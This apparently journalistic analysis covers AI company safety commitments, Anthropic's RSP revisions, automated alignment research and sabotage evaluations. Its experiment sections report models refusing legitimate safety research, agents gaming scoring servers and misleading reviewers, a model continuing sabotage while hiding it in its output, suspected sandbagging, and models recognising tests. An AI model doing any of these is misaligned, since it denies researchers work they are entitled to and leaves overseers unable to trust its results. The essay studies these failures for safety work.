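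Evidence is also mixed on whether working at an AI company keeps people from pushing for legislation. Coxon told TIME that his colleagues were almost resigned to the race and had decided to keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. But in July, people still working at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help slow automated AI development.

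### The case for staying

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made a well-known case for staying. He imagined an AI company in a great hurry, where only about ten employees take the danger of misaligned AI seriously. They can't stop the company, but they can report what they see and apply safety measures that researchers already understand, if these demand little enough for managers to tolerate.

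According to this argument, the foothold is worth having even though it has little power. In Robinson's story of the ignored alarm, for example, an engineer with no say over the company's strategy could cut a delay of two and a half hours to seconds by connecting the alarm to an automatic shutdown. The engineer would still need someone's consent, because false alarms would interrupt expensive training runs.

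Researchers who stay also worry about who would replace them. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that his former colleagues can either stop and let less conscientious people take their place, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. One person's choice may matter less than this suggests. If a researcher would catch ten serious problems and the replacement would catch eight, staying means catching two more.

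Bengio, however, wrote to many people at once. A company can replace one careful researcher, but it could not easily replace half its safety staff, because so few people do this work. It would have to slow down or carry on with fewer safeguards. If competition is strong enough to make a company break its safety promises, as sceptics argue, it is probably also strong enough to make the company carry on without its safety staff, which counts against the sceptics' own case. Sceptics can reply that a mass departure would shock governments into acting and would strengthen organisations such as LawZero. That political response is uncertain, and paddo points out that attracting many views is not the same as changing policy.

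Staying at a company in order to report on it also has limits. OpenAI recently dismissed three employees for what it called mishandling sensitive information, and its former chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, objected that everything depends on what the information was, as 爱范儿 reports. An employee who fears dismissal may say less than someone who has already left, though someone who has left soon stops seeing anything new.

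Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, a nonprofit evaluator, because he doubts that the political will for a slowdown can form while nobody outside the AI companies can see what is happening inside them. He wants stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent checks that companies meet those standards. METR does not build AI models, so it has no launch of its own to protect, but it still needs the companies to give it access.

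Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, made the opposite choice. According to 新智元, on September 9 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its committee with final approval over safety decisions, even though he thinks the risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near future is too large to ignore. Bengio's advice is less persuasive for someone in that position than for a junior researcher whose findings a manager can set aside.

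## The case for adjustable commitments backed by common rules

Supporters of the third position agree with the sceptics that a company is unlikely to keep an expensive safety promise while its rivals ignore the danger, and conclude that companies should stop making such promises. They think these promises do damage even before a company breaks them, because staff work on the wrong safeguards and managers feel pressure to call the risks small. They want each company to commit only to what it can do alone, publish its safety goals and an honest account of its risks, and revise its plans as it learns. The expensive limits would come from laws that bind every company.

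Anthropic is the main example. In February 2026 it gave up its promise to stop training or deploying models if safeguards fell behind capabilities. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his latest proposal for binding limits on the whole industry.

### The promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was going to reach the next level of dangerous ability before the required safeguards were ready. The policy set out these levels, and the safeguards each would require, in tiers called AI Safety Levels. It was the first frontier safety framework, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

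From the start, a footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think the company still gave the impression that its promise was binding, and failed to correct it. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

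Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic is responsible for this impression. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he says a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He wanted to get companies to put safeguards in place sooner, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks.

### How a promise can distort safety work

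Karnofsky bases his defence on what he saw inside Anthropic, where the policy worked well at one tier and badly at the next. The third tier, ASL-3, covered models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had to make such models hard to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards. That took help from many departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have managed it without a public goal that everyone knew the leadership supported. He is less sure that the goal deserved so much effort.

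To meet the next tiers, as staff understood them, Anthropic would have had to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from state-backed hackers. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that security ready in time, short of pausing, possibly for years, or deploying models only in very limited settings. Staff could try measures that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement did not take effect. Anyone who concluded that a model had reached those abilities would be committing the company to a pause, and Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

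Karnofsky works for Anthropic and designed the replacement, so he is not neutral. But a company gains little by admitting that its own promise put pressure on its risk assessments, and Anthropic's log of policy updates partly supports him. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. A sceptic would say that Anthropic removed the threshold just as its models reached it. Karnofsky replies that he had been pushing for the rewrite for a year, and that a change at the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies.

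Karnofsky also argues that a pause would have persuaded nobody. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this situation the "grey zone" and expects AI companies to spend a long time in it. He thinks a company that paused there would look alarmist and would help its rivals raise money and recruit.

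### What Anthropic promised instead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals did, but reduced security against state hackers to a recommendation. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

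Public reporting is meant to make up for some of the loss. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it considers ambitious but achievable, and openly grades its progress without promising to succeed. Karnofsky compares this to a runner who finishes faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record. By April 2 the company had launched the "moonshot" security projects on its first list and set more detailed goals for them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which covers some models used only internally. An outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

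Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will hold back until it can do the same. Neither promise applies in a close race against at least one careless competitor, which is the situation that most worries both Cotra and the sceptics.

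Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept its promise, it would either have paused and fallen behind or used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred an open admission. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they object that the company largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

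### Later versions and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four more revisions by July.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for careless rivals; up to six months between full assessments, instead of three |
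| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two thresholds for automated AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No pause commitment; roadmap, risk reports and some external review |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
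| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | New threshold for automated research; fewer staff must see unredacted risk reports |

Anthropic was adjusting its commitments long before version 3.0. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to keep out. It reasoned that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk.

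The later revisions gave the most new authority to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's ordinary shareholders that elects part of the company's board. Since April 29 the Trust has been able to require an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Under version 3.0 the company only had to consult it. The Trust and the board must also approve a risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors pose the same dangers anyway. But the board can change the policy after only consulting the Trust, so it could take these powers away.

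A less visible change in version 3.4 may matter more. The compulsory outside review and the two promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

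Anthropic has clarified that the second test looks only at the overall pace. Suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without AI tools, and the tools brought it back up to ninefold. AI would then be responsible for half the year's progress, measured in triplings, yet the model would not count as highly capable by this test. Anthropic reasons that progress in such a case might well continue at its old rate instead of accelerating. That is sensible if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement, but AI could be doing much of the research for some time before outside review became compulsory.

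### Weaker pause commitments across the industry

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally near danger thresholds. OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, and Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments from earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

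The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that several of the reviewers, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, have significant concerns about advanced AI. These views are little reason to doubt that the pledges are weaker, because anyone can compare the old and new policies, but they are more reason for caution about the claim that Anthropic's retreat damaged everyone else's frameworks. Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse, but neither they nor the reviewers show that any company did. The reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the highest mark of the nine, a B−.

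OpenAI's response to the summer's Hugging Face break-in shows how little a written threshold may settle. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the break-in might have crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. Besides pausing training for two weeks, OpenAI disabled the unreleased model involved, but it had not confirmed whether the threshold was crossed, and outsiders could not tell whether the break-in had triggered its pledge.

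### The common rules on offer

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 28, senior people at competing companies supported the idea of common rules. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing" automated AI development, because the world lacks them. They do not ask any company to slow down now. By Nolan's account, the companies want a neutral party that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. The letter does not specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would decide.

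The Institute for Progress (IFP) tries to fill that gap with conditional thresholds. The government and companies would agree in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what point. A company that passed that point would have incentives to move researchers and chips out of the dangerous work, as Fist and Khan also propose. IFP wants the US government's AI testing institute to draft guidelines for this switch, including how to divide resources between capabilities and safety and how to keep companies commercially viable.

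In effect, the guidelines would recommend an industry-wide safety share for crunch time, but they would not bind anyone. IFP does not think the current level of automation justifies such measures, and it does not ask companies or the government to commit to them. It thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce rules within the United States, but a reliable agreement with other countries would probably need new technology to check compliance.

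Amodei has moved towards binding rules in stages. Earlier in 2026, he explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had at first backed only transparency laws, because a law written before the risks took shape could burden companies and still miss the worst dangers. By the time he wrote the piece, he thought the risks had arrived. He proposed rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

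Amodei's November plan goes further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets it out as principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training as well as releases. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

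The power over training and the waiting period would cover internal deployment, which rules about releases do not. If a much stronger model arrived every six months, say, the waiting period would take up a third to a half of that interval. During it, safety staff could study the model before it was used to develop its successor, but only if they had enough access and compute.

Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than Amodei's essays. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Amodei's earlier essay called for evaluators authorised and inspected by the government, but under the leaked bill evaluators would need no licence. The government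 could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

### What to do until the rules arrive

Anthropic gave up its promise in February. Nine months later, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled. Until common rules exist, any company can cite the need for them as a reason to do less on its own.

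Promises that depend on competitors make this worse. If four companies each promise to pause if the other three do, all four can keep their promises without ever pausing, because each is waiting for the others. A law could end the wait by setting a date for everyone to pause. Karnofsky doubts that companies could coordinate a pause themselves, because some competitors close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, only binding law can impose the expensive limits, yet in February he did not expect sufficient regulation. Williams and Freund conclude that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for strong rules. Amodei's later proposals partly answer this criticism, but the leaked bill does not support his case.

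Karnofsky replies that the public lost little protection. He does not believe any leading company would have paused for long on its own, so the old promise mostly gave false comfort. Dropping it also makes clear to governments that they cannot leave safety to the companies. This is a good argument about pausing, but it is much less persuasive about less demanding promises, which a company can keep even if its rivals don't. Williams and Freund suggest several, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for the goals in the roadmap, or a requirement that the board approve the deployment of models above a certain ability. A reserved safety share is a promise of this kind. It would burden the company every month, but far less than a halt would, and the company could keep it without predicting which safeguards will matter in 2028. Someone can therefore accept Karnofsky's case against fixed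 pause commitments and still want fixed footholds.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The plan for common rules has also attracted suspicion because of who is proposing it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. Karpf, who supports regulation, had made a related criticism in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but objects to giving so much influence to the head of the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

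Whether the charge is fair depends on which companies each rule would burden. The waiting period would most burden whichever company had the strongest model, which in late 2026 could well be Anthropic. Compulsory testing is harder on small developers, although Amodei would apply it only to models above a certain amount of compute. The leaked bill fits the charge best, because a high legal bar for blocking models and the removal of some state laws would help every large AI company. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposals, so they evidently did not see the proposals as a trick to hold their companies back. But established companies could all gain from rules that newcomers struggle to meet. IFP thinks policy should be designed to avoid this danger, and warns against any regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies.

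Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined the calls for a bill, though Stanton thinks the White House may resist. If Congress has not passed a law by 2028, the year company leaders give for full automation, the companies will go through the transition relying largely on plans they can rewrite themselves.

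## Whether safety teams can turn automated research into safety results

Reserving a share of AI labour for safety is worthwhile only if AI agents can do useful safety research and people can tell good work from bad. Cotra expects both to be possible for much technical work.

Experiments from 2026 show fairly clearly that agents make fast, cheap progress on problems that have a good automatic measure of success, though they sometimes cheat. Evidence about research that depends on judgement is scarcer and less encouraging.

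### From a question to a safer model

Suppose a safety team wants to make a chatbot less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. The team first has to decide that sycophancy is worth working on. Then it needs a measurable goal, such as the share of false statements the chatbot corrects in a fixed set of conversations. Agents can try hundreds of training methods and score each one. Someone has to check that the best-scoring method makes the chatbot more truthful, and not just more likely to contradict everyone. Finally, engineers have to build the method into the training of a model that people use, or turn it into a monitor for a model in use.

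| Step | People | Compute | Privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | To judge which failures matter | Little | To see failures in unreleased models |
| State a measurable goal | To design and validate tests | Some | If the failure appears only in the newest models |
| Run many attempts | Few | A lot | Only for work on the company's own models |
| Check the results | To inspect methods and interpret scores | For hidden tests and monitors | To test on production models and read agents' reasoning |
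| Use them in training or monitoring | Engineers, and managers who agree | A lot | Always |

Agents have made the biggest difference to running attempts, which is also the easiest step to do outside a company.

### An open problem with a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the open alignment problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. People will face a larger version of this problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The experiments used two small open models, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better.

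Their measure was the "performance gap recovered":

(strong model's score − teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score here is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the best possible score is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers 0.5 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. They had separate workspaces but shared code and findings in a forum. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because they could submit unlimited answers to the scoring server and so could select methods that happened to suit the test.

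The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. To extract the correct answers, agents changed a single prediction, resubmitted the whole set and checked whether the score had risen. On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it and ignore the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

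The honest methods transferred unevenly to new tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second best recovered 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's judgements. Even so, only someone with access to the commercial model could have discovered that the method might not work on it.

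### Ten familiar failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader job (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, sycophancy and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model. Each attempt could use about half an hour on one GPU. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

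The scoring made it harder to score well with a trick. The researchers measured each failure with three to five tests and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on three tests and none on the fourth scored zero. They rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also hid one test per failure from the agents.

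For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on the secret test. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly still worked when another AI probed the models in conversation. When agents optimised against only one test, the improvement did not generalise. A safety team therefore needs several good tests for each failure and must keep some of them secret.

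Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could not test their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefited from luck. The researchers who ran the study do not treat this as a direct contest. The difference in cost is easier to interpret, at about $4 an hour for an agent's inference and $150 for a person.

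The agents did no better when they started from a human idea. In the April study, giving the agents vague but different starting directions had helped a lot. The two studies suggest that, on scored problems, people now contribute more by building tests than by proposing methods. Wen and colleagues also concluded that designing evaluations was becoming the main bottleneck.

Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor look for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. One reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied the format of a test into their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the AI that confirmed the cheating was Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, so it may share their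 blind spots.

### Cheap attempts and expensive ones

Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, plus the GPUs. A university group could afford that, and the code for both studies is public, so safety research of this kind doesn't need an institutional foothold.

It takes more compute when the failure is slow to appear. One GPU can run 48 half-hour attempts in a day. If researchers had to watch an agent work for three days to see whether a method had helped, the same GPU could run only ten attempts in a month. Chen and colleagues expect this to slow alignment research relative to capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. A reserved share of compute would matter much more for these slow failures than for the ten in the study.

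Safety teams also need a foothold to work on unreleased models. In a smaller trial in the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version.

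This trial resembles the plan for crunch time more closely than the others, because a weaker model was improving its successor. It also avoided the problem with Sonnet 4, since the search took place on the large model itself. But the agent was optimising against the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the 65% figure may be too high. The researchers did not test whether the gains would last through further extensive training. Anthropic described the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the trial measured only ten failures, and a released model has to behave well in many other ways.

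Agents also do routine safety work outside such trials. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that agents at Google DeepMind compare a model before and after a change in training and tell researchers how its behaviour has shifted. Several alignment projects have used these agents. Another tool, Gram, audits models for a tendency to sabotage and then looks for the cause of any bad behaviour it finds. Shah and Farquhar do not report how much time these tools save. OpenAI's September figures do not separate safety research from other research, so outsiders can't tell whether agents help the company's safety staff as much as they help other staff.

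### Research without a score

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" research tasks from "fuzzy" ones. Experts can verify the result of a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. Fuzzy tasks have no clear standard of success, and people are systematically wrong on some of them. An important fuzzy task is deciding whether a large body of test results shows that the next model is safe.

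Capabilities researchers can usually find out quickly whether they were right by training a model and running a benchmark. Alignment researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause a disaster by giving it the chance, so they have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and judge what it implies. In the paper, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warn that automated research could lead a company to release a dangerous model in good faith, even if no agent intends any harm.

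Training rewards agents for research that looks right to human reviewers, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Some will also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for.

Combining many results is harder still. Suppose, for illustration, that ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own aims. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. But if they all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail if it is false, the chance is at least 5%. Automation makes this problem worse because copies of one model share training data and ways of reasoning, so a thousand more studies by the same agents would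 barely reduce the 5%.

Tests of open-ended research support the concern about checking automated work. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) evaluated 117 papers that agents wrote with little guidance across 13 fields of computer science. The papers looked competitive to reviewers who saw only the manuscripts. When reviewers also examined the code and experimental records, they judged the quality to be far below that of human work, and none of the papers met the standard of a leading venue.

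The two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) found that agents could manage GPUs and run large experiments without help. Experts found the agents' first hypotheses interesting. But when the evidence went against those hypotheses, the agents struggled to find a new approach, and they misjudged which criticisms deserved a response.

Both papers are about AI research in general and predate the models released in the autumn, so today's agents may well do better. Even if they do, manuscripts are likely to keep looking better than the work behind them, because better writing can widen that gap. AI help for reviewers won't necessarily fix this. Shah and Farquhar report that people checking an AI's factual claims became much more accurate when they had AI-generated evidence. But also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too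 much and lower their accuracy.

Anthropic hopes that progress on the weak-to-strong problem will help people train agents to evaluate fuzzier research. If a weak teacher can reliably bring out a strong model's abilities, people could use the same methods for this training. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people need some way to judge performance on a task before they can confirm that the training has carried over to it. Breaking a hard judgement into easier parts may help, but someone still has to decide how much each part matters and how the uncertainties are connected. So far neither side has an experiment that settles this.

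### Whether agents would sabotage the work

A team also needs to know whether its agents are trying to do the work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a model act as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company, using an imitation of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. A second model played the staff and made up the results of any commands the first model ran.

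Each scenario asked the assistant to monitor or change a model's behaviour, for example by producing training data that would make the model less inclined to protect itself. The assistant always had opportunities to do the job badly. The scenarios differed in the purpose and method of the research, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether it was helping to modify itself or a different model.

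They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI grader flagged a few transcripts, but people who reviewed them found only false alarms. Refusal was the more common problem. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often declined safety research that they considered inappropriate, such as work to reduce a model's autonomy. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help format some text for the study itself. Open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, but the safety team still can't use the model for the work it refuses.

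UK AISI later ran a larger round with 297 scenarios, described in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and again found no spontaneous sabotage. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused.

A new test placed each model partway through a task that another model had begun to sabotage. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning revealed the sabotage but its output made the work look harmless, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A reviewer who saw only the finished work could be misled, so safety staff need to see the agents' reasoning too. Even the institute lacked access to GPT-5's reasoning in the first round.

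The main weakness of both rounds is that the models may have known they were in a test, so a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of escaping notice could have passed. In the first round, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The simulation was convincing for ordinary coding, where the best model could tell it from real use only 62% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise because the tasks were unusually sensitive. In the later round, every model could reliably spot the test when asked.

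Even if the models didn't suspect they were being tested, finding no sabotage in the 297 scenarios would leave some risk. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, that result is compatible with a true sabotage rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a team that ran 5,000 similar tasks could have about 50 sabotaged results.

OpenAI has admitted to a similar gap. Transformer reported in September that OpenAI had concluded in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that if the model covertly "sandbagged", or did badly on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked. That is one employee's suspicion, and OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra was better aligned than earlier models. But if he is right, giving safety a larger share would produce less research than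 the number of agents suggests.

### More agents or more checking

Checking the agents' work does not yet seem to limit progress on scored problems. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. Nobody has shown the same for an overall judgement about whether a model is safe.

A company could test whether more automated research improves safety by giving several similar safety teams the same number of people but different numbers of agents, say 10, 100 and 1,000. After three months, outsiders would apply each team's accepted results to a production model and measure failures for which the teams had no tests. If the teams with 1,000 agents reduced those failures much more than the others, the additional agents would be making the model safer.

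If the biggest teams submitted far more results than other teams but outsiders could confirm no more of them, checking would be limiting their output. Suppose 20 people each spend 20 hours a week checking results, and each result takes four hours, so they can check 100 a week. If their agents already produce 200 a week, doubling the number of agents would only add to the backlog, while a tool that halved the checking time would let them check all 200. The company should then spend any additional money on reviewers and better tests.

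A team under pressure might instead check faster and less carefully, so no backlog would appear. To catch this, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one group use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another group tries to find them with AI help. If reviewers found 90 of 100 hidden errors in a small collection but only 50 of 100 in one ten times as large, the extra research would be worsening their judgement. Researchers outside the companies could run this test now with public models.

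## Compute pledges for safety work

A safety team that could make good use of thousands of AI agents still needs chips to run them, and it will need those chips just when they are most valuable to the rest of the company. A compute pledge is meant to settle this competition for chips in advance. OpenAI made the best-known pledge in 2023, and it went badly.

### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team would work out how to get AI systems to do what people intend even when the systems are much smarter than people, and it aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over the same four years in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

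The plan was an early version of the one the leading companies have now. The team would build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up the work. To align that researcher, the team needed a way to train AI on tasks that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help evaluate the answers. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests caught them.

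This work takes a lot of compute, and the promise seemed generous. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20%, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers with new projects could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. Executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

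In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, the same problem Anthropic's agents worked on in 2026. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had stymied the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The team had to persuade executives to grant it compute every few months. That arrangement would fail Bowman's LeCun Test, because it stops working when the executives are unsympathetic.

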